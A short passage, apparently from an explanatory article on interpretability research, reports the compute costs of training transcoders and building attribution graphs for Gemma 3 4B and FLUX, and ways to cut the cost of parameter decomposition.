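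Transcoders need less compute, but still a lot. Yang and colleagues needed about 60 hours on eight H100 processors, or about 480 processor-hours, to train PLTs for Gemma 3 4B. Building a graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100, but finding out what its roughly 1,000 features respond to took another 20 hours. For FLUX, one graph took about 40 minutes, and the team built about 150 of them while looking for mechanisms to test.

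Bushnaq and colleagues suggest reducing the compute needed for parameter decomposition by running it only on text relevant to one behaviour, which would recover only the subcomponents used on that text. Another option is to decompose just the change in weights that fine-tuning produces.
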